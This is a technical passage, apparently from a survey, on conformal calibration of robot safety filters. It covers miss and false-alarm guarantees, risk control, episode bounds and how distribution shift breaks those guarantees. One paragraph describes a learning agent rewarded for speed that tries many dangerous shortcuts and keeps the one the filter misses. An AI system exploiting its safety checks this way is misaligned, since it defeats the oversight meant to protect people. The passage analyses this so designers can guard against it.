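Designers often have many successful runs and few failures, so they calibrate many failure detectors on the successes. The rank argument then bounds the false alarm rate. The designer records the highest danger score in each successful run and sets the threshold so that a new successful run exceeds it with probability at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ this takes at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score across all of them. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this use of the highest score as simple but conservative.

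*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to robots that learn from demonstrations to do surgical tasks such as picking up a needle or pulling tissue aside. Its score measures how far the camera images depart from what a model trained on successful demonstrations predicts, given the robot's commands. With the wrist camera, the main model detected 95.6 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5 per cent of successful runs. Averaged over four training runs, the figures were 93.4 and 4.7 per cent.

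Only the false alarm rate has a guarantee here. The detection rate was measured on the 320 failures in the test, 230 of which the researchers induced, for example by making the gripper open or overlaying drops of blood on the image. The bound would hold even if the detector missed a new kind of failure or never raised an alarm at all.

A third design calibrates on the critic's overestimates of safety. Tabbara and colleagues start from a learned Hamilton-Jacobi value. From each calibration state they run the backup policy and compute the safety value that it actually achieves. The nonconformity score is

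$$\max(0,\ \text{learned value} - \text{achieved value})$$

which is zero if the critic was right or too pessimistic. They subtract the conformal quantile of these scores from every learned value, and the result is a lower bound on the achieved value with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Their filter switches to the backup policy when this lower bound is zero or less.

The probability in this bound is over all states, not just hazards. Suppose 2 per cent of the calibration states are hazards, from which the backup policy fails. A lower bound that is wrong for 5 per cent of all states could be wrong for every hazard. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 2 per cent among hazards would require $\alpha = 0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004$, and so at least 2,499 calibration states. About 50 of these would be hazards, which the designer would still have to find.

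The discount causes another problem because Tabbara and colleagues apply it to the achieved value as well as the learned one. The car sliding across the ice towards a wall would have an achieved value of about 3.8 metres, even though it is certain to hit the wall. If the critic also outputs 3.8 metres, the measured error is zero and calibration corrects nothing.

| Calibration data | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
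|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Miss rate | Refusal rate |
| Safe cases | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
| States of all kinds, with the value that the backup policy achieved | A lower bound on that value for most states | Miss rate, if hazards are rare |

The third design gives the size of the critic's error in metres and does not require anyone to decide which calibration states count as hazards. But for a safety filter the miss rate usually matters most, and only calibration on hazards bounds it directly.

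### Calibrating a robot on real spills

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, calibrated a filter on hazards with a physical robot arm. The arm tilts an opaque bottle, either empty or filled with rice, over a plate. Spilling more than five grains counts as a violation. The critic uses a latent world model, a network that compresses camera images into a code and predicts how a planned sequence of actions will change it. A classifier turns each predicted code into a probability of a spill, and the plan's score is the highest of these probabilities.

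One model used only the camera, and another also used a touch sensor on the gripper, which helps to tell a full bottle from an empty one. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the plans that went on to cause a spill, so a hand-picked threshold of 0.2 would have missed most of them.

For calibration, they let the robot spill rice 50 times and recorded the score of the plan that caused each spill. Their target was a miss rate of 12 per cent. Since 0.12 × 51 is 6.12, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. This was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

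| Filter | Threshold | Full bottle: spills in 50 trials | Empty bottle: pours allowed in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 7 | 30 |

Seven spills in 50 trials is 14 per cent, which is slightly above the target but well within chance. Calibration gave the two filters the same measured miss rate, so the better critic's advantage appeared only in blocking fewer harmless pours. The filter with touch blocked 40 per cent of them, and the camera-only filter blocked 82 per cent.

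In a second task, the robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hot plate before the wax overheated. With a camera-only model, the learned backup policy left the pan on the plate in 85 per cent of trials, a fault that a better threshold would not have fixed. Kim and colleagues fixed it by training the model to predict infrared images too, although it still received only camera images. The new backup policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

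### Labels from a human observer, without held-out data

Collecting fifty failures is practical when each failure is a rice spill, but not when each is a drone crash. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses each hazard for both training and calibration. A person watches quadcopter flights, possibly in simulation, and stops any flight that becomes unsafe. The state at that moment is recorded as an error state. The critic's score is the distance from the current state to the nearest error state, so here a low score means danger. A better version subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state from this score.

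The method computes the distance from each of the $N$ error states to its nearest neighbour among the others. The threshold is the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$-th smallest of these distances, and the system raises an alarm whenever the score is at or below it.

The rank argument still holds, although this appears to break the rule against calibrating on training data. If we add the new error state to the old ones and measure the distance from each of the $N+1$ states to its nearest neighbour, the distances are exchangeable because every state is treated the same way. The designer cannot compute these distances in advance because the new state is unknown. But adding a point can only shorten the old states' distances or leave them unchanged, so the distances computed without it are at least as long. The resulting threshold is therefore at least as high, which can only add alarms.

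They tested this on a simulated quadcopter whose controller had no information about four obstacles and crashed in 52 per cent of flights. With 25 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate their method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent. They also calibrated standard classifiers in the usual way, using 15 unsafe flights for training and 10 to set the threshold, which raises the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed to 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. Their method separated safe from unsafe flights better than all of these classifiers except a random forest with balanced classes, which did about as well.

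The method also worked with camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. Over 20 random splits, each with 30 unsafe flights for calibration, the average miss rate stayed below the target.

The guarantee covers whole flights, since a flight without any alarm also has no alarm at its error state. But an alarm at the error state counts as a success, even though it is too late to help if the observer stops a flight only when it hits something. The observer therefore has to stop flights early or mark a state several steps before the failure.

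Feldman and colleagues then used the alarm, with a target miss rate of 10 per cent, to change how the quadcopter flew. Whenever the planned path entered the suspect region, a backup controller steered towards a recorded safe flight. In 50 simulated flights, this cut the crash rate from 52 to 14 per cent. When the ordinary controller was instead made to avoid the suspect region at all times, 32 per cent of flights crashed, and the errors were now concentrated near the corners of obstacles. A critic trained offline on only 25 errors, as in *Recovery RL*, left the crash rate at 50 per cent.

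### How many accepted actions are hazards

A bounded miss rate does not bound the chance that an accepted action is a hazard. That chance also depends on the refusal rate and on how common hazards are among the proposals. If a share $p$ of proposals are hazards, the miss rate is $m$ and the refusal rate is $r$, then

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

If a filter has a miss rate of 2 per cent and a refusal rate of 15 per cent, and 1,000 of 10,000 proposals are hazards, it accepts 20 hazards and 7,650 safe actions. About 0.26 per cent of the accepted actions are then hazards. If a riskier task policy proposes 6,000 hazards in 10,000, the filter accepts 120 hazards and 3,400 safe actions. The share of hazards among accepted actions rises to about 3.4 per cent, roughly thirteen times as high, although the filter's error rates are the same.

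The quality of the critic matters just as much. Kim and colleagues tested each of their filters in 100 pouring trials, half of them with full bottles. The camera-only filter allowed 16 pours, of which 7 (44 per cent) were spills. The filter that also used touch allowed 37, of which 7 (19 per cent) were spills. If a critic's scores are random, the share of hazards is the same among accepted actions as among proposed ones, however low the miss rate.

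The calibration uses only hazards, so the bound on the miss rate doesn't depend on how common hazards are. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from their calibration data, and the results hardly changed. A designer can therefore collect hazards deliberately, provided they resemble the ones the task policy will propose.

A designer who can estimate how often violations occur can choose the miss rate $\delta$ to limit how often they occur without a warning. The chance that a flight becomes unsafe without a warning is at most $\delta$ times the share of flights that become unsafe. Feldman and colleagues wanted this chance to be at most 5 per cent in tests with a real quadcopter. The observer had stopped 52 of 100 simulated flights, so they set $\delta$ to 0.05/0.52, or about 0.096.

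Bounding the share of hazards among accepted cases requires a different kind of sample. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw states at random from the region that the critic accepts and run the learned avoidance policy from each. For three simulated cars that must not collide, they drew 3,684,118 states, and the policy failed from 731 of them. They concluded with 90 per cent confidence that at least 99.979 per cent of the accepted region was safe. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a bound of this kind to decide how far above zero to set the threshold on a learned safety value.

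These percentages depend on how the designer draws the states. A task policy that spends most of its time near the edge of the accepted region may enter the unsafe 0.02 per cent of states far more often than a random draw would. The method also needs a simulator, since nobody could run millions of such trials with real cars.

### Conformal risk control

The rank argument treats every missed hazard alike, although a scrape at walking pace is not as bad as a crash at full speed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal calibration to losses that vary in size. Let $\lambda$ be the filter's level of caution, so that a higher $\lambda$ means a lower threshold on the danger score. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration example $i$. The loss must never rise as $\lambda$ rises, and it must never exceed a known maximum $B$. The designer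 picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

and the expected loss on a new exchangeable example is then at most $\alpha$. This also requires that the most cautious setting keeps every loss at or below $\alpha$.

The proof compares this choice with the one the designer would make if they knew the new example's loss function. They would then choose the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps the average loss over all $n+1$ examples at or below $\alpha$. Each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the new one, so the new example's expected loss at that setting is also at most $\alpha$. The actual rule replaces the unknown loss with $B$, which is at least as large, so the resulting setting is at least as cautious. More caution cannot raise the loss, so the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$.

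If the loss is 1 for a missed hazard and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to the one for ranks. With 199 hazards and $\alpha = 0.02$, the number of misses plus 1 can be at most 4, so the filter may miss three calibration hazards, as before. If the loss is instead the impact speed as a fraction of the car's top speed, the losses can still total at most 3, which allows three crashes at full speed or twelve at a quarter of it.

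Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a network that marks the pixels belonging to gut polyps in medical images. The loss was the share of polyp pixels that the network missed, and the target was an average loss of at most 10 per cent. With 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.87 per cent over 1,000 random splits.

The guarantee no longer holds if more caution can raise the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. More caution can raise the share of hazards among accepted actions, because a stricter threshold may remove more safe actions than hazards. It can also raise any loss that includes a penalty for needless refusals.

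They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This is useful only if the original loss almost always falls as the setting becomes more cautious. Suppose refusing a safe action incurs a loss of 0.3. The most cautious setting refuses everything, so the replacement loss for a safe action is at least 0.3 at every setting, and no target below 0.3 can be met if most actions are safe.

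Two later papers consider less conservative options. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with one that adjusts only the average loss. The adjusted average is never higher and often lower, but its rule omits the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two steps. The first shows that losses that fall with caution make the choice of setting stable when one example is left out, and the second shows that this stability bounds the expected loss. Other kinds of loss can therefore have a guarantee if the designer can show stability in another way.

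Whether a safety filter's loss falls as its threshold gets stricter depends on how the designer measures the loss. A stricter threshold can only reduce the number of hazards accepted from a fixed list of recorded proposals. But it can increase the number of crashes per drive, because an early refusal sends the car along a different path, where it may meet hazards it would otherwise have avoided.

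## What the guarantee averages over, and how many safe actions it costs

The rank argument bounds the miss rate for one new hazard, averaged over calibration sets and over hazards of all kinds. Any stronger guarantee requires more data, more refusals or further assumptions.

| Guarantee for | What it bounds | What it still averages over |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The chance that the filter accepts a new hazard | Calibration sets, episodes and states |
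| A whole episode | The chance that it accepts any hazard in a new episode | Calibration sets and episodes |
| The calibration set drawn | The miss rate of the threshold in use, at a stated confidence | States |
| Each state | The chance that it accepts a hazard in that particular state | Calibration sets |

### From one step to a hundred

Suppose the car's filter has a 2 per cent chance of accepting a hazard at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability that it accepts none in 100 steps is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13 per cent, so about 87 per cent of 100-step drives contain at least one accepted hazard.

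A miss rate of 2 per cent is less alarming than this if most proposals are safe. If one proposal in six is a hazard, the chance of at least one miss in 100 steps is about 28 per cent. Misses may also cluster, and could all fall in the same 2 per cent of drives. But a guarantee for single actions doesn't determine how the misses are spread, and without independence the only general bound is the sum of the chances at each step. With a 2 per cent chance at each of 100 steps, that sum is 200 per cent, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 100 per cent.

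*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) found in simulation that the longer the agent operated, the more likely it was either to fail or to get stuck because its filter allowed no action. A stricter conformal level made failures rarer, but at the strictest settings the agent got stuck so often that it completed fewer missions than the baseline agent.

One remedy is to divide the error budget by the number of steps. To keep the chance of any miss in 100 steps at or below 2 per cent, the designer allows a 0.02 per cent chance of a miss at each step. These chances add up to 2 per cent, and the chance of any miss can't exceed that sum, however the misses cluster. But the rank argument then needs at least 4,999 hazards instead of 49.

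*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) divides the budget in this way for a simulated robot that moves among other agents. One network predicts the agents' positions over the next seven steps, and calibration sets the size of a circle around each predicted position. A second network is trained to imitate the robot's original controller while keeping the robot out of the circles. With four other agents, collisions fell from 49 to 10 in 1,000 runs and time-outs from 14 to 8, while the average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. With circles based on a Gaussian model of the errors, the average time was 10 seconds.

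Ten collisions in 1,000 runs match the 1 per cent target, but the guarantee doesn't explain the match. Splitting 1 per cent over the 80 steps of an average run leaves 0.0125 per cent per step, which requires at least 7,999 calibration trajectories. With only the 1,000 available, the algorithm picks the 1,001st-smallest error, which it defines as infinite, and infinite circles would leave the robot nowhere to go. The circles tested were finite, so the experiment must have used a looser level than the algorithm prescribes.

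The guarantee also assumes that the second network avoids every circle, although its training only penalises it for entering one. It further assumes that the other agents behave the same whatever the robot does. To check the second assumption, Strawn and colleagues compared prediction errors in runs where agents came close to each other and in runs where they kept their distance. The errors looked nearly identical except in the few runs with the largest distances.

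### Scoring an episode by its worst step

The second remedy calibrates on whole episodes. For each recorded drive with at least one hazard, the designer keeps only the lowest danger score among its hazards, because the filter misses something on that drive exactly when this score is below the threshold. The rank argument then applies to drives. With 49 such drives, the designer can bound the chance of any miss on a new drive with hazards by 2 per cent, however long the drives are. The threshold is lower than for single hazards, but it reflects how the misses cluster in the recorded drives instead of a worst-case assumption about clustering.

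Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, compared both remedies in a method they call conformal safety analysis. A network learns to predict the system's states under a given policy. Calibration on 1,000 trajectories puts a region around the predicted state at each step, so that a whole new trajectory stays inside its regions with probability 90 per cent. For the worst-step version, the score is the largest weighted prediction error in a trajectory, and 100 of the 1,000 trajectories serve only to choose the weights. The method then draws 2,000 new starting states and counts those from which no region touches an unsafe state. If $V$ of the $N$ starting states pass, the bound is

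$$P(\text{safe}) \ge \left(\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that a trajectory leaves its regions, here 0.1, and $\beta$ is the permitted chance that the sample of starting states is misleading, here 0.05. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the bound is only 83 per cent.

In most of the seven test settings, dividing the budget and scoring by the worst step gave almost the same result. The errors to allow for were similar at every step, so the best weights were nearly equal. On one simulated quadcopter, dividing the budget did better.

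Ma and colleagues also trained policies to do well on this test. On CartPole, their policy had a high guaranteed probability of safety over 50 steps (2.5 seconds) or more, while none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On the quadcopters, two of the comparison methods also had guarantees over long horizons, but only because the drone had learned to stay where it was.

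Their theorem has a gap because it assumes that the regions contain the trajectory with 90 per cent probability from every fixed starting state, while split conformal calibration guarantees this only on average over starting states. We can avoid this assumption by adding the probability that a starting state fails the check to the probability that a trajectory leaves its regions. If these are at most 3 and 10 per cent, at least 87 per cent of trajectories are safe.

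An alarm that comes too late can still count as a success under a bound on misses per episode, as with the quadcopter alarm of Feldman and colleagues. Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) make the lead time part of the guarantee in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*. Their method adds a warning system to a trained policy, and the user chooses how far ahead of a failure the warning must come. They prove that the rate of failures without a timely warning stays below any limit the user sets, provided the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable.

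For a car that needs ten steps to stop, a warning nine steps before the crash would count as a miss. A longer lead time should make false alarms more common, since the signs of danger are weaker early on. Katz and colleagues therefore train the warning system to raise few false alarms. In small Markov processes, where they could calculate the lowest possible false alarm rate, the system's rate came close to it. They also tested the training method on simulated humanoid walking and quadcopter flight. When they deliberately broke exchangeability, the rate of failures without a timely warning rose fairly gently. This is encouraging, but the proof no longer applies in that case, so the result is evidence only about those tests.

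### The calibration set actually drawn

A designer normally draws one calibration set and sets one threshold, whose true miss rate may be well above the average. If the old and new hazards are independent draws from one distribution and no two scores are equal, the miss rate $m$ of a threshold at the $k$-th lowest of $n$ scores follows a Beta distribution:

$$m \sim \text{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k), \qquad P(m > x) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}x^i(1-x)^{n-i}$$

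In the second formula, the miss rate exceeds $x$ only if fewer than $k$ calibration hazards come from the lowest-scoring share $x$ of all hazards. The mean of the distribution is $k/(n+1)$, the same value the rank argument gives. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only this mean, while the tail gives the probability of drawing a calibration set that leads to a high miss rate.

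With 199 hazards in each calibration set and the threshold at the fourth-lowest score, the miss rate averages 2 per cent over calibration sets. But about 44 per cent of calibration sets give a higher miss rate, and one in 20 gives a miss rate above 3.85 per cent. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports the same pattern in its experiments. The average over calibration sets met the bound, but many individual failure predictors did not.

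That paper calls it non-trivial to reduce the share of bad predictors with conformal prediction, but when the data are independent, lowering $k$ is enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most 2 per cent, a designer with 199 hazards lowers the threshold from the fourth-lowest score to the lowest. With 1,999 hazards, the designer lowers it only from the 40th-lowest score to the 30th-lowest. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) instead uses the Beta distribution to calculate how large a calibration set a given confidence requires.

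*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes an older bound by Vladimir Vovk that relies on Hoeffding's inequality. This bound is simpler but much looser for small miss rates. In the example with 199 hazards, it guarantees only that the miss rate is at most about 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* stresses that exchangeability is not enough for these results. Suppose only 200 hazards exist, and the designer calibrates the filter on 199 of them chosen at random. The remaining hazard is exchangeable with the rest, and before the draw the filter has a 2 per cent chance of missing it. But once the designer has drawn the calibration set, only one hazard is left, so the chance of missing it is either 0 or 100 per cent.

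The same binomial sum gives an exact bound from test episodes. The designer fixes the filter and the policy, runs $n$ independent episodes and counts $v$ violations. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the rate $p$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

If a filter has two violations in 50 runs, an observed rate of 4 per cent, the true rate could be as high as about 12 per cent. Even with no violations in 50 runs, it could be as high as 5.8 per cent. For Strawn and colleagues' ten collisions in 1,000 runs, the upper bound is about 1.7 per cent. This test counts every violation, including those caused by late alarms or a poor backup policy. But it covers only the policy tested, and it isn't valid if the designer tries several filters on the same episodes and reports the best.

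### Certifying whole policies

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole policy as the unit of calibration, to help decide whether an operator should deploy a newly trained controller in a factory. For each policy, a search looks for operating conditions, such as sensor noise and delays, at which the policy starts to fail. A network uses the search results to predict a risk between 0 and 1. The policy is then tested in fresh scenarios and labelled unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of them.

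The nonconformity score is 0 for a safe policy and 1 minus the predicted risk for an unsafe one. The rule adds the conformal quantile of these scores to a new policy's predicted risk and deploys the policy only if the sum is at most 0.05. If the predicted risk alone is above 0.05, the rule rejects the policy. In the remaining cases it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

If the old and new policies are exchangeable, the chance that a new policy is both unsafe and deployed is at most 10 per cent. The share of unsafe policies among the deployed ones can be higher. If the rule deployed one policy in five, half of the deployed policies could be unsafe without breaking the bound. The rule also needs a good risk predictor to deploy anything. With 500 calibration policies, the quantile is the 451st-smallest score, so the rule can deploy a policy only if at most 49 of the 500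 are unsafe policies with a predicted risk below 0.95.

In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of the policies deployed under the rule were unsafe, and the rule reached a definite decision on 88.6 per cent of all policies. The competing method with the fewest unsafe deployments reached a definite decision on 79.8 per cent, and 8.6 per cent of the policies it deployed were unsafe.

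Jang and colleagues say that policy selection violates exchangeability. Suppose 4 per cent of randomly trained policies are unsafe but pass the test. If an engineer trains 20 and deploys the most productive one that passes, there is a 56 per cent chance that the 20 include at least one such policy. If unsafe policies tend to be productive because they skip precautions, the engineer will often pick it, so the deployed policy will be unsafe more often than the 4 per cent rate for a random policy.

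The calibration pool came from 18 combinations of training settings with 28 random seeds each, which the paper calls a practical approximation to an exchangeable pool. A policy trained with other settings may not belong to this population. The guarantee also depends on the operating conditions. When these differed from the specified conditions by 10 per cent, 7.2 per cent of deployed policies were unsafe. When they differed by 30 per cent, 19.4 per cent were unsafe, and repeated recalibration reduced this to 9.2 per cent.

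### Why no guarantee can hold in every state

A guarantee that holds on average can still fail for an entire group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95 per cent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, a passenger in a car would want the miss rate to hold on the road they are on, not just on average across roads.

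No method can guarantee a low miss rate for every state and every distribution without becoming useless. Suppose a filter guaranteed a miss rate of at most 2 per cent in every state. Take any safe action, such as driving slowly down the middle of an empty street, at an exact position and speed. Then imagine a second world that is the same, except that one time in a billion the car is in exactly this state and the action is hazardous.

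A calibration set of a few thousand cases would almost never contain this event, so the designer would see the same data in both worlds and build the same filter. The guarantee also applies in the second world, where the filter has to refuse the action for at least 98 per cent of calibration sets. The filter must therefore refuse the action about as often in the first world, where it is safe. The same argument works for any state and action, so the filter has to refuse nearly everything. A filter that ignores the data and refuses 98 per cent of actions at random would do just as well. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves the general result this way.

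The proof assumes that states vary continuously, so no exact state occurs twice. If states are sorted into a limited number of groups, the designer can set a separate threshold for each group. A miss rate of 2 per cent both in alleys and on wide streets then requires at least 49 hazards from each.

Barber and colleagues also considered a compromise in which the bound must hold for every group that makes up at least a given share of cases, without the designer naming the groups. If a filter misses 0.2 per cent of hazards overall, no group with a tenth of the hazards can have a miss rate above 2 per cent, because the misses in that group alone would exceed 0.2 per cent of all hazards. Guaranteeing the overall rate requires 499 hazards and a much lower threshold. They prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better. The designer can get more useful guarantees by restricting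 the groups in advance, for example to sets of similar cases. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews later methods, some of which make the error rates more even in experiments but still guarantee only the average.

### What a 2 per cent miss rate costs

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compared filters with the same guaranteed miss rate and found that some refused twice as many safe actions as others. The filters take as input a code that an encoder network computes from camera images. If the encoder gives a safe situation and a dangerous one the same code, the filter has to treat them alike.

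To measure how often this happens, Mootz and colleagues group recorded actions into cells with similar codes and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

The overlap is provably the lowest possible refusal rate for a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, along with all the safe actions in that cell, which are the actions counted in the numerator. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches the minimum.

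They tested three encoders on a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. A block sits at a random place in the maze and is visible only in the camera images, while the ball's position and speed are also available as numbers. The first encoder belongs to a world model trained without safety labels. The second belongs to the same model when it is also trained to predict safety labels. The third is a separate, smaller network trained only on safety.

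The data were 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8 per cent of the actions were hazards. Calibration used one hazard drawn from each of 598 episodes and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score, which gives a miss rate of at most 2 per cent. There were also 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. The table gives averages over 200 calibration draws, except for the overlap and the scene pairs.

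| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.96–0.97 | 0.302 | 0.018 | 0.153 | 0.00 |
| World model trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 0.318 | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.10 |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 0.161 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.86 |

The filter on the plain world model had an overall miss rate of 1.8 per cent, within the target, but it accepted 15.3 per cent of the hazards caused by the block. It met the target because it caught nearly all the wall hazards. Its code barely represented the block, so it treated both scenes of every pair the same way, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. A separate threshold for block hazards wouldn't fix this, because the filter could catch more of them only by also refusing the same actions when the block is elsewhere.

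The overlap ranked the separate encoder first, but it is a poor estimate of the refusal rate. The filters in the table use a trained classifier that can tell actions apart within a cell, so they refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. The overlap also depends on how finely the designer divides the data. With half as many groups of codes, it rose to 0.52–0.54 for the separate encoder, and with twice as many it fell to 0.37. The refusal rate also depends on more than the encoder. A classifier given the true positions of the ball and block had all the information, yet it refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions, more than the classifier on the separate encoder.

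The price of a low miss rate also rises steeply as the target gets stricter.

| Target miss rate | World model: safe actions refused | With safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |

Refusing safe actions can stop a robot from doing its job. Mootz and colleagues ran the planner in 150 episodes. In 109 of them, the block did not cut the ball off from its goal. Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of these goals. With the filter on the plain world model it reached 39 per cent, and with the one trained on safety labels 32 per cent. With the separate encoder it again reached 72 per cent. The separate encoder also reduced the share of all episodes that ended in a wall contact from 37 to 6 per cent. The 2 per cent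 bound doesn't apply to any of these runs, because the calibration hazards came from random actions and the planner chooses its own.

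## Why a changed policy breaks the guarantee

The rank argument requires new hazards to be exchangeable with the calibration hazards. When a filter acts on its own scores, exchangeability can fail for four reasons: the steps of an episode depend on one another, the filter's interventions change which states the system reaches, a new threshold changes those states again, and training changes the task policy.

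### Dependence between the steps of an episode

A margin that covers prediction errors on single steps may not do so over a whole drive. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, tested a filter for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The filter predicts speeds and distance a tenth of a second ahead, assuming the car in front keeps its speed, and adds a margin for prediction errors. Calibration on 500 single steps with random cruising commands gave a margin of 0.092. This margin covered the error on 97 per cent of new steps of the same kind, above the target of 90 per cent. But in 120 simulated drives of 500 steps each, in which the car in front braked, the error exceeded the margin at least once in every drive. About 79 per cent of the drives still kept the required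 distance.

The large errors came in clusters, and about 97 per cent of them fell in periods when the car in front was braking or speeding up. If that car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the filter's prediction of its speed is off by 0.4 metres per second after a tenth of a second, more than four times the margin. The error is about the same on each of the 20 steps of a two-second braking manoeuvre, so a designer who counts the steps as 20 calibration cases is counting one manoeuvre 20 times.

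Taking one random state from each recorded episode removes this dependence, but the resulting bound covers only a randomly chosen step of a new drive. A filter that fails on one step of every 50-step drive has an error rate of only 2 per cent at a random step.

### Interventions and new thresholds

Suppose the designer collects calibration hazards while the car drives without a filter. Nearly all of them are head-on approaches to an obstacle, because the car crashes soon afterwards. With the filter on, the backup policy swerves. The task policy then takes over beside the obstacle and steers back towards the goal, so many of the new hazards are sideways approaches at close range. If the critic is worse at recognising these, the miss rate rises, just as it did when the car moved into narrow alleys.

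*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this effect for robots controlled by vision-language-action models. The filter changes which actions the robot executes, and those actions affect the states that follow. The new mix of states depends on the policy, the filter and the environment together, so matching it in advance is generally infeasible.

The designer could collect the hazards with the filter on, but calibrating on them produces a new threshold, which changes where the filter intervenes. Hazards collected at a threshold of 0.2 might lead to a threshold of 0.12. The car would then swerve earlier, and hazards from those drives might lead to 0.15. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a circular dependence, because the margin determines the controller, whose trajectories determine the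 margin.

The size of the effect depends on where the errors come from. Zhou and colleagues also calibrated a bound on the largest error in each drive and then changed the filter's margin. The bound covered 165 of 180 drives before the change and 164 after it. A likely reason is that the largest errors came from the braking of the car in front, which followed a fixed script regardless of the filter.

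Real drivers react to the cars around them. A wider safety margin changes how the controlled vehicle moves, the other agents respond, and their responses change the prediction errors the designer used to calculate the margin. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call this "endogenous distribution shift".

### Which labels survive a new task policy

Training can steer the task policy towards the critic's mistakes. If the calibration hazards consist of 50 equally common dangerous shortcuts and the filter misses one, its miss rate is 2 per cent. A learning agent that is rewarded for speed and loses little by crashing may try all 50 and keep the one that the filter accepts. The filter then misses every hazard the agent proposes, even though the critic and threshold have not changed.

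The old calibration data may still be useful after a change of task policy, depending on the kind of label. For a task policy $\pi$, the distribution of the data has two factors:

$$P_\pi(s,a,y) = d_\pi(s,a)\,P(y \mid s,a)$$

Here $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the system reaches state $s$ with proposed action $a$, and $y$ is the label. If the label records whether the backup policy can still prevent a violation, a new task policy changes only $d_\pi$. This is covariate shift. Reweighting the old data can in principle correct it, if those data contain the kinds of cases that have become more common.

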